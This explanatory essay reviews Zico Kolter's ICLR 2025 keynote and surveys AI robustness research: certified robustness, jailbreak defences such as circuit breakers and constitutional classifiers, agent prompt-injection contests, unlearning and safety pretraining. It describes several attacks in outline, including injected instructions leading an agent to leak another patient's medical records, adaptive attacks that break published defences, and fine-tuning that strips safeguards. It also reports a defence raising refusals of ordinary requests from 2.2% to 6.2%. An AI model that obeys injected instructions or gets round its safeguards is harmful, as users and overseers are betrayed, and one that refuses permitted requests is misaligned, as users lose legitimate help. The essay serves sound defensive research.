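# Zico Kolter's ICLR 2025 keynote, "Building Safe and Robust AI Systems"

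## What was announced and what was said

"Building Safe and Robust AI Systems" was the opening keynote of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest yearly meetings on machine learning. Zico Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it at the Singapore EXPO on 24 April 2025. ICLR scheduled it from 9:00 to 10:00 in Hall 1 Apex and set aside overflow rooms. It was one of six invited talks at a conference that drew 11,039 people from 85 countries, all but 604 in person, according to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025).

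Kolter received his doctorate from Stanford in 2010 and joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty after two years at MIT. OpenAI appointed him to its board of directors in August 2024, citing his work on AI safety and the robustness of machine learning classifiers (OpenAI, 2024). He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop a model release, and chaired it by the time of the talk. He still chaired it in September 2026, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). ICLR also introduced Kolter as co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and as a chief expert at Bosch. His ties to these three companies matter a little for what follows.

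A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its developer then adapts it to follow instructions. The developer also sets a policy, or rules about what the model may produce, such as a rule against harmful output. In *AI Safety and Robustness*, which announced a talk in October 2024, Kolter (2024) called the built-in measures that enforce these rules "guardrails". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an LLM to produce what the policy forbids. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In a famous 2015 case, a faint pattern of noise over a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon.

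In his abstract for *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (2025), Kolter argued that developers need to be able to enforce their policies strictly, and that adversarial attacks have traditionally let bad actors get around those policies. He promised to cover recent progress on robustness to jailbreaks, on safety pretraining (shaping the data in a model's first and largest training stage so that it learns safe behaviour from the start) and on preventing unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs. He would also identify the areas he thought most crucial for future work. Eighteen days after the keynote, on 12 May, he gave a colloquium at Caltech, *Recent Advances in AI Safety and Robustness* (2025), with an identical abstract.

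That makes it look like a stock abstract, and ICLR had warned when it announced the keynotes that titles and abstracts could change. The title stayed the same, but the talk seems to have been mostly about something else.

### Two people in the audience

ICLR said session recordings would become public a month after the conference, but no recording or transcript of this talk has turned up. Everything below about what Kolter said in the talk therefore comes from two attendees who wrote about it online.

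One attendee took detailed notes, which cover the talk from its opening to its parting advice and give names and years for most of the research. The notes begin with a complaint that the talk was really about making an impact with academic research, not about safe and robust systems. The other attendee wrote a few lines about the keynote in a conference diary, *My experience at ICLR 2025*, and called it a brilliant talk about impactful academic research. The diarist remembered reflections on landmark papers and remarks that machine learning's truly transformative phase came around 2015 and that industry now drives the field more than academia does.

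Both accounts contain small mistakes. The note-taker credited a 2015 paper on machine translation with introducing softmax, a much older function that turns scores into probabilities. ICLR (2025) credits the paper with introducing a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a model use different parts of a sentence as it translates. The note-taker also wrote "complex" in places where Kolter almost certainly said "convex". The diarist listed AlphaGo among the landmark papers. AlphaGo was not an ICLR paper, but ICLR's *Main Conference* list for 2015 includes an earlier paper on choosing Go moves with neural networks, which may have been on the slide.

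These mistakes come from writing quickly and don't affect the outline of the talk. The two attendees agree on the subject, the importance of 2015 and the shift towards industry, and there is no sign that either copied the other, so one can be fairly confident of those points. The details of the argument come only from the note-taker, so a particular phrase or emphasis could easily be wrong.

### The argument

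Put as a chain of premises, the case in the notes goes roughly like this:

1. Papers from around 2015 changed the field, and people at the time had a persistent sense that their work was going to do so.
2. That sense has faded, even though the conference has grown from about 31 papers to about 3,700.
3. Kolter's own group has spent the ten years since on ideas that seemed promising, most of which did not have that kind of impact, and one can say why.
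4. Academics can still matter without a fundamentally new direction. Progress is speeding up, and working with industry is very important.

The figures are right. ICLR lists 31 papers in the main conference of 2015, and ICLR counted 3,704 accepted papers in 2025.

To support the claim about his own group, Kolter described four lines of its work: optimization and implicit layers, certified robustness (mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer), the empirical study of deep learning, and AI safety. The abstract's topics of jailbreaks, safety pretraining and distillation all came up under AI safety, as did unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Kolter thus presented the advertised material as the last of four examples of what academic research is good for. Most of his argument about impact rests on the examples of implicit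 layers and empirical study, which support opposite conclusions.

### Implicit layers

Kolter came to AI from convex optimization, the study of bowl-shaped problems in which any low point is the lowest point. According to the note-taker, he wanted to build what he knew best into neural networks.

A neural network is a stack of layers. An ordinary layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, which are the parameters that training adjusts, and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For an implicit layer, the designer instead specifies a condition that the output has to satisfy, and a solver finds an output that satisfies it.

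In OptNet, from 2017, the condition is an optimization problem. The layer's output is the z that minimises

½ zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h,

where earlier layers can supply the quantities Q, q, A, b, G and h. This covers a lot of familiar ground. Ask for the non-negative z closest to an input x, for example, and the answer is max(0, x), which is just ReLU. But the layer can also impose hard constraints that an ordinary layer could only approximate. Training works because one can differentiate the equations that hold at the solution, without retracing the solver's steps.

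Kolter's examples of this programme's results included a network that solved Sudoku puzzles from images of handwritten digits, and models that learned to reduce the cost of a later decision instead of the error of a forecast. According to the note-taker, he also recalled that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted OptNet would be as big as ResNets, the design that made very deep networks practical. This account is third-hand, but it gives an idea of the hopes for the work.

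Deep equilibrium models, from 2019, push the idea further. Take a network in which every layer has the same weights and receives the original input x again, so that each layer computes z_{k+1} = f(z_k, x). If the values settle down, adding layers eventually changes nothing, and the output is a fixed point:

z = f(z, x).

A deep equilibrium model skips the stack of layers and solves this equation directly. Suppose f(z, x) = 0.5z + x. Starting from zero, ten layers produce about 1.998x. Infinitely many would produce 2x, which is also what one gets by solving z = 0.5z + x in a single line of algebra. For training, one differentiates both sides of the fixed-point equation with respect to the parameters θ and rearranges:

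dz/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

Everything on the right depends only on the final z, so the computer doesn't need to store the intermediate values. Memory use stays constant however long the solver runs, and the model needs only one layer's worth of weights. According to the notes, these models beat ordinary transformers, the standard architecture of LLMs, in some settings.

The equilibrium models were slower because the solver has to evaluate f again and again. According to the note-taker, Kolter said they took twice as long as networks of normal depth. For example, if the solver needs twenty passes through one layer, the equilibrium model does twice the work of an ordinary network with ten layers of the same size, though it has a tenth of the weights.

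Industry wanted the opposite tradeoff, with more weights and less compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer might hold 64 parallel sub-networks, and a small router sends each token to two of them. The layer then has the weights of 64 sub-networks but does the computation of only two for each token. Kolter reportedly said that mixture-of-experts models won out because companies had room to store more weights but were limited by compute.

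This is plausible, but the extra computation can't be the whole explanation. Developers now use a lot of extra computation when a model answers, because it improves the answers. Someone would probably have adopted a model that took twice as long if it had been much better. This fits the verdict in the notes that the idea was promising, but not transformative enough to justify the change of architecture. According to the note-taker, Kolter also said that people are looking at equilibrium models again as a way to use extra computation at answer time.

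### Studying networks that already exist

According to Kolter, by 2020 universities could no longer compete with companies at building the largest models. They could still run basic experiments quickly, look for regularities, and hope that someone in industry picked them up. The notes compare this to a biology or physics of deep networks. Kolter had given a keynote titled *Is this really science?* and subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy" at a 2024 workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks.

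His first example at ICLR was the edge of stability, a 2021 finding about gradient descent, the basic procedure for training a network. It repeatedly moves the network's parameters downhill on the loss, a measure of the network's error, by an amount that depends on a step size η. In a simple bowl with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Above that value, every step overshoots by more than the last. For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Many proofs about deep learning therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

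Real networks violate the assumption. During training, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η (200 for a step size of 0.01), then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. The step size therefore determines where the sharpness settles, whereas textbooks advise choosing the step size based on the sharpness. The effect is clearest when each step uses the whole training set, which large-scale training never does, so it is more useful for showing what the theory gets wrong than for deciding how to train an LLM.

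Another result gives a way to estimate a model's error without labelled data. Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, disagree on new inputs at a rate close to their error rate.

The match between disagreement and error follows from calibration. Suppose that, over many training runs, a share p_k of the networks assigns an input to class k, and that the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that among inputs with those shares, class k is the right answer a fraction p_k of the time. Then the chance that one network is right and the chance that two networks agree are both the sum of p_k × p_k over all the classes, so disagreement equals error. This argument depends on calibration, which tends to fail when the new data differ from the training data.

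Agreement-on-the-line, from 2022, addresses that harder case. In 2021, Miller and colleagues had found that when many models' accuracy on familiar data is plotted against their accuracy on a different kind of data, the points often fall on a straight line, once both axes are suitably rescaled. Kolter's group found that agreement between pairs of models often falls on a line too, with nearly the same slope. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so one can draw the agreement line from unlabelled data, measure a model's accuracy on the familiar data, and use the line to estimate its accuracy on the new data. The pattern breaks down for some shifts in the data, but usually for agreement and accuracy together, so a scattered agreement plot suggests that the estimate is unreliable.

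Kolter showed a slide asking whether anything had gone wrong with this line of work, and apparently answered no. He judged implicit layers by whether industry adopted them, and by that standard they failed. He seems to have judged the empirical work by whether it taught people something, and OptNet did well by that standard too. The notes give no example of a company changing how it trains or tests models because of the edge of stability or agreement-on-the-line, though there may well be some. Without such examples, the difference between the success and the failure is partly due to the different standards Kolter applied. In the notes, he also seems to regret that academics went from developing models to analysing the ones that big labs build.

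### Hindsight and strategy

The comparison with 2015 is weaker than it looks because Kolter took his examples from the Test of Time awards, which are chosen with ten years of hindsight. According to ICLR, the 2025 chairs reviewed the 31 papers from 2015 and picked two for their lasting influence. Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, was the winner, and the translation paper was the runner-up. A few others on ICLR's list also became famous, including the paper with the panda, but "Deep Narrow Boltzmann Machines are Universal Approximators" is on the same list and is far less well known. Most research groups active in 2015 did not produce a paper as influential as Adam either. If the share of award-winning papers were the same in 2025, there would be about 239 of them, and no one will know which until around 2035.

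Kolter could still be right that something has changed. Suppose the field can absorb only half a dozen transformative ideas a year, however many papers people write. That would be one paper in five at the 2015 conference and about one in 600 in 2025. A researcher walking past the posters would notice the difference even if science as a whole had lost nothing. If so, the growth in the number of papers would explain the lost spark, and academics would have less to diagnose than the talk implied.

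Industry was already part of ICLR in 2015. The conference schedule in Nuit Blanche's *Saturday Morning Videos* (2015) lists keynote speakers from Facebook and Google DeepMind, and a paper written jointly at Baidu and UCLA. The two papers that won awards came from universities, though, which supports Kolter's contrast. In 2025 Google alone presented more than 125 papers, according to Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2025* (2025). That is four times as many as the whole main conference had in 2015, but only about 3% of the 2025 total. Industry hasn't crowded academics out of the programme, but it has the compute to build the largest models.

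Danqi Chen of Princeton addressed the same problem in another keynote two days later. According to the abstract ICLR published, she agreed that industry leads the training of language models almost entirely, but thought academics should train models anyway. She suggested work on small but capable models, better training data, and methods for refining models whose weights are public. Kolter's examples of what still works lean towards studying models and finding their weaknesses. The two answers are compatible, but Chen's gives a new doctoral student a clearer idea of what to work on.

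Kolter advised students not to worry if their research doesn't seem strategic. He reportedly said that great ideas often come from chance and curiosity, and that senior faculty should support young researchers, including the unconventional ones. This advice fits poorly with the rest of the talk. If implicit layers failed because they used more compute to save parameters when industry needed the reverse, the natural lesson is to think harder about what industry needs. And according to the notes, Kolter recommended turning to AI safety because too few people work on it, which is a very strategic way to choose a topic.

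The best way to reconcile the two is to say that nobody in 2017 could have known that compute would be the tighter limit or that mixture-of-experts models would win, and that a field that can't predict its winners should try many different approaches. The notes end with Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can. That would fit this reading, although the note-taker didn't record what Kolter made of it. Trying many approaches is good advice for a field but riskier for a student, who can pursue only one or two. This reading also doesn't fully explain the group's own case, since timing the equilibrium models in 2019 would have shown that they were slow.

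## Robustness, from guarantees to jailbreaks

Kolter seems to have judged certified robustness most harshly of the four lines of work in the keynote. It began with the reasonable complaint that attackers in 2017 kept breaking the defences researchers proposed against adversarial examples. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) pointed out that attackers had broken many of the defences at the latest ICLR before the review period ended. Wong and Kolter wanted a defence that would also hold against attacks nobody had invented yet.

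A classifier is certifiably robust at an input x, out to a radius r, if one can prove that it gives the same answer for every input within distance r of x. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the classifier is both correct and certifiably robust. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, but it covers only changes up to size r. Most of the trouble with this research comes from the threat model, which is the description of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve.

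### Two ways to get a guarantee

Suppose an attacker may change every pixel of an image by up to ε. The final scores the attacker can reach form a complicated shape, the adversarial polytope, and checking all of it exactly takes far too long for a network of useful size. Wong and Kolter drew a simpler, convex shape around it. If no point in this larger shape changes the network's answer, no attack within the ε limit can change it.

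The complications come from the bend in the ReLU function. Say the number ẑ entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative ℓ and a positive u. Wong and Kolter replaced the exact rule z = max(0, ẑ) with a triangle of allowed values:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

With ℓ = −1 and u = 1, an input of 0 produces 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. Allowing these extra values makes every constraint linear, so finding the smallest lead the right class could have over a rival becomes a linear program. If that lead is positive for every rival, the proof is complete. Solving a linear program for each image and each rival would be slow. But any feasible solution to the dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the lead, and Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network finds such a solution. This made the bound fast enough to compute that the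 network could be trained against its own worst case.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a network whose error was provably below 5.8% against any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest competing method guaranteed only an error below 35%. But digits are easy to classify, and this approach didn't scale to the networks people use for photographs.

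Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by not looking inside the network at all. Take any classifier, make many copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and return the class that wins the most votes. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier picks the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then no change smaller than

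R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't shift by much, however strangely the classifier behaves. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

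The guarantee is real, but it covers only very small changes. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. On an image with colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach this limit by changing one colour value of one pixel by 64% of its range. If a change of the same size R were spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph, each value would change by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

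On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and accuracy on unaltered images was 44%. Since nobody can compute p_A exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left up to a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. Predictions without a certificate needed far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds.

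### Kolter's verdict

According to the note-taker, Kolter said bluntly that robust models were expensive and much less accurate, and could still handle only a tiny amount of noise. Researchers were working on a toy problem and couldn't solve even that. Industry preferred models that performed well and was happy with "good enough". The note-taker also wrote that threat models adapted to existing research, which probably means that people studied the attacks their mathematics could handle.

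The complaint that certification takes too much computation is now partly out of date. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change as the input changes. If the scores can change at most L times as fast as the input, the top score's lead of M over the runner-up can't disappear within a distance of M/(√2 L). With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network and no noisy copies of the input, so an unlucky sample can't make the certificate wrong.

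The complaint about accuracy still stands. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this kind of network to two billion parameters and improved on earlier versions by about eight percentage points. Its best model for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0% of ImageNet images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4%. In 2019, randomized smoothing reached 57% accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at the same radius, though its guarantee is slower to compute and slightly weaker.

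Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that a certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would be certified everywhere and be useless. Worse, if an attacker has already altered an image, the wrong answer can also be certified. Cullen and colleagues fear that people will hear "guaranteed" and drop their other precautions, and they call the likely result "security theater".

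This criticism holds for a single certificate for an image of unknown origin. It matters less for the test-set figures, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% on a test set at a radius of 0.5, an attacker who stays within that radius can't push its accuracy on those images below 49%. The weak point is the assumption that the attacker will stay within the radius. Rotating a photograph slightly can take it far outside the radius, though a person would barely notice the change.

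Certification software can also fail. A proof about real numbers does not automatically apply to a program that rounds them. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a certification program that other researchers formally checked, finding errors that led it to certify 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius within which adversarial examples were plentiful.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification by arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that only a proof can end the cycle of new attacks and new defenses. Both points seem correct, but the ImageNet models above fail this requirement on at least half the images, so it is hard to see who would insist on it. Brau and colleagues mention that the mathematics is also used to simulate audio circuits and to calibrate the noise that protects private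 training data. For securing image classifiers, though, Kolter's verdict holds up apart from the point about cost.

### From images to prompts

A technical obstacle to doing the same with LLMs is that attention layers have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change relative to their input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image models.

Even if that were solved, there would be a bigger problem, because the requirement "small change, same answer" does not fit jailbreaks. It makes sense for image classifiers because an attacker in this threat model starts from a real photograph and has to leave it looking the same. Someone writing a jailbreak has no original to preserve and can rewrite every word, as long as the model produces the forbidden material. Small changes to a text should also sometimes change the answer, since adding two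 letters turns "legal" into "illegal".

Researchers have produced certificates for text anyway, usually by counting edits. SmoothLLM, the earliest formal certificate against jailbreaks, alters random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama 3, Meta's open model, from 84.2% to 1.2%. But its certificate applies only when the attacker changes a bounded amount of text, so it doesn't cover prompts written from scratch.

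### Circuit breakers

In 2023 Kolter's group showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically and that these often transferred from one model to another. The notes include no other work specifically on jailbreaks, although Kolter promised in his abstract to cover progress on robustness to them. Either he didn't discuss defences in the talk or the note-taker left them out.

Kolter helped develop a defence called circuit breakers as an adviser to Gray Swan. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. The model can still produce the harmful text, so an attacker who gets past the refusal faces no further defence. Circuit breakers therefore target the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes to produce each token.

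The training goes roughly like this:

1. Collect examples of harmful responses, and a second set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For models that already refuse well, drop the harmful requests and keep only the responses, so that the refusal habit doesn't get in the way.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and train another copy alongside it.
3. On the harmful examples, penalise the new model when its representations point in the same direction as the original's. The penalty is max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)), where r_old and r_new are the two representations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 once they are at right angles.
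4. On the ordinary examples, penalise any distance between them, ‖r_old − r_new‖, so that normal behaviour stays put.
5. Add the two penalties, putting most of the weight on redirection at first and moving towards equal weights by the end.

If this works, a model that starts to produce something harmful will become incoherent or refuse, and this should happen whichever prompt it was given. The defender has to cover the kinds of harmful output, which are far fewer than the prompts that might lead to them.

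Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers in ten settings, nine of which were attacks not used in training. Average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on a small Llama 3 model and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. A version of the Mistral model trained against one particular attack averaged 31.7%, and its score on a ten-point instruction-following test dropped from 7.6 to 6.0. With circuit breakers, the score was 7.5.

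With the defence, the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%, an increase users would notice. Although the defence covered new attacks, it protected less well against categories of harm unlike those in the training examples. The work also dealt only with single-turn conversations. Schwinn (2024) re-tested the defence in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and concluded that some of its robustness claims may be overestimates.

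In the abstract for his October 2024 talk, Kolter wrote that attackers had tried for a month to break an LLM "we have deployed" and had failed. The result was striking because people generally assumed at the time that a determined attacker could break any model. Kolter didn't state in the abstract who took part, what they stood to win or what counted as a break, and how much the result proves depends on those details. He also had a stake in the company selling this kind of protection, which is a reason to prefer tests by outsiders.

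### Jailbreak resistance in 2025 and 2026

Since then, Gray Swan's public contests have moved towards AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Agents are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that offered money for successful attacks across several kinds of harm. In one attack, a participant got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

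*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from a later contest, with 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of misbehaviour in tool use, coding and operating a computer. The organisers kept at most nine attacks for each pairing of a model with a misbehaviour, and the average was seven. An average so close to the cap suggests that most pairings had plenty of successful attacks, although some had none. The organisers gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and to its American counterpart.

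The contest now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with the UK institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners. The scenarios involve leaking private data, destroying data, compromising systems and moving money. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agent software already in commercial use. Companies are still paying for these contests, which suggests they don't think the problem is solved.

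Attackers have also got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to each defence, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

To stop jailbreaks, the big laboratories have come to rely on separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. In Anthropic's original design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier screens the user's input and another screens the model's answer as it is generated. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses it to generate large amounts of synthetic training data, and can revise it when new threats appear. The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many different harmful requests.

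*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that uses less compute and is harder to jailbreak. A classifier now judges each answer in the context of the conversation, which helps against attackers who disguise the content. The system runs its compute-heavy checks only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged. It also uses probes, which are small classifiers applied to the model's internal representations.

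Kolter and his co-authors had tried something similar in the circuit-breaker paper. The better of their probes cut the attack success rate on the Llama model from 32.6% to 6.8%, averaged across five settings, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers in that test didn't know about the probe, however. The paper had called input and output filters cumbersome and often vulnerable. Developers seem to have made them less cumbersome since then, partly by borrowing the idea of monitoring what happens inside the model.

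Some outside evidence suggests that layered safeguards can work. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions, so the gap probably reflects how much work each developer had put into its safeguards. The result would have been hard to imagine when Kolter's group published its attack in 2023, though it covers only a few dangerous subjects and developers have since released newer models.

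### What strict enforcement could mean

The strict enforcement that Kolter called for in his abstract, taken literally, requires a proof that no prompt will get the model to break a rule. Nobody has such a proof, and the certificates for text offer no obvious way to get one, since they all assume a limit on how much the attacker can change.

A low measured attack success rate is much easier to get than a guarantee, but much weaker, because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can also learn from the failures and post a successful prompt online. The 3.8% rate for circuit breakers was an excellent result for a 2024 research paper, but a developer with millions of users could not call it strict enforcement.

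The third possibility is to make attacks take a lot of money, skill or patience. FAR.AI tried to measure this, and people usually judge locks and safes the same way. It seems the most useful standard for LLMs, because attackers have limited amounts of all three. By that standard, a couple of developers had something like strict enforcement for a few subjects in mid-2026. In October 2024, Kolter claimed only that the "practical robustness" of LLMs had improved substantially, which is closer to this standard than to a proof.

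Kolter counted industry's settling for "good enough" against certified robustness, yet the best jailbreak defences are "good enough" solutions too. An attacker's cost also depends on which other models are available. A developer that makes its own model very hard to jailbreak has enforced its own policy, but an attacker who only wants the forbidden information can go to a rival's model and spend less than $300.

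## Safer training data and outputs that resist copying

According to the note-taker, the rest of Kolter's safety research starts from the premise that LLMs learn toxic material in pretraining, that developers rely on later training to make them "unlearn" it, and that fine-tuning often undoes that later training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and anyone who can download a model's weights can do it.

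The premise seems right. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps. A developer who accepts this can try to remove the knowledge properly afterwards or to keep the model from learning it at all. Kolter's group has worked on both approaches.

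### Teaching a model to forget

It's hard to tell whether a model has forgotten something, because nobody knows exactly what it was trained on or how it would behave without some of that data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They started fixing details like birthplace and genre in advance because, in an early version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "whispers" or "echoes" in the title. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 answers, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also trained a comparison model that had never seen those authors, which should be indistinguishable from the first model if unlearning works perfectly.

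To compare them, Maini and colleagues computed a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If the model still finds that answer much more likely than "romance", it hasn't forgotten her, even if it claims not to know. A statistical test then compares the two models' ratios. The score, called forget quality, is the test's p-value, and a score below 0.05 means that the test can tell the models apart.

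The simplest of the four methods they tried makes the right answers less likely by running training in reverse. The others also train on the authors the model should remember, or teach it to reply that it doesn't know. None of them worked. With two authors to forget, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model stayed useful but never scored above 0.01. With more authors, some methods passed the test but left the model useless, and one unlearned model answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". In one run the damage was worst for the other invented authors, milder for real authors and slight for general facts, which suggests that a model stores related facts in overlapping ways. Kolter presumably meant this when, according to the notes, he said that forgetting harms a model's usefulness.

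TOFU has become the standard test for unlearning, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), and methods have improved. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 on the two-author task, which is a big improvement. But that task has only 40 questions, so the test could miss a modest difference. It also can't show whether a little fine-tuning would bring the facts back.

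Maini and colleagues were concerned with privacy, particularly the case of a person who appears in a single article and wants a model to forget the article. Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is spread over many documents and mixed with useful science. I would be surprised if that knowledge were easier to remove.

### Safety pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried changing what the model reads in the first place. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

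1. Score web text for harm from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two cheaper classifiers learned to score the rest. Each text gets the higher of their two scores, so that less harmful material slips through.
2. Rewrite texts that score 1 to 3 so that they explain the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
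3. Turn the worst texts, scoring 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons. Then turn those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
4. Scatter a special warning token through harmful passages, at 5% of the positions, and never put it in safe ones.
5. When the model writes, keep several possible continuations going. At each step, discard the half that the model thinks are most likely to be followed by the warning token, and choose the most probable of the rest.

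They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with harmful requests from standard test sets. Right after pretraining, the ordinary model complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After both models received the usual safety training, both rates fell to nearly zero, so safety pretraining appeared to make little difference at that point.

The difference came back when they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with nothing harmful in it. The headline improvement, from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from this stage. Maini and colleagues also added the ingredients one at a time:

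| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Full procedure, with warning tokens | 8.4% |

They credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but in their own figures the refusals produced a larger one (8.5 points against 5.1), and the warning tokens a larger one still. Introducing the tokens only after pretraining left attack success at about 30%, which is good evidence that the timing matters. The changes to the data barely changed general ability, which averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, against 42.8% for ordinary web text.

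These results support Kolter's premise about as well as an experiment on small models can. They show that the safety training survives when a customer teaches the model maths without meaning to break it. But the experiment did not test customers who try to remove the safety training, or jailbreaks written to defeat this particular defence.

### Facts and habits

The second row of the table suggests that deleting bad text from the training data isn't enough to make a model safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship" because they think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

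O'Brien and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents, and in some versions a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to drop in the last stage of training. On a multiple-choice test of related biology, which excluded questions a model could guess from the options alone, accuracy fell from about 44% to 34%. Random guessing would score 25%. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

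They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breakers, the defence Kolter had helped develop.

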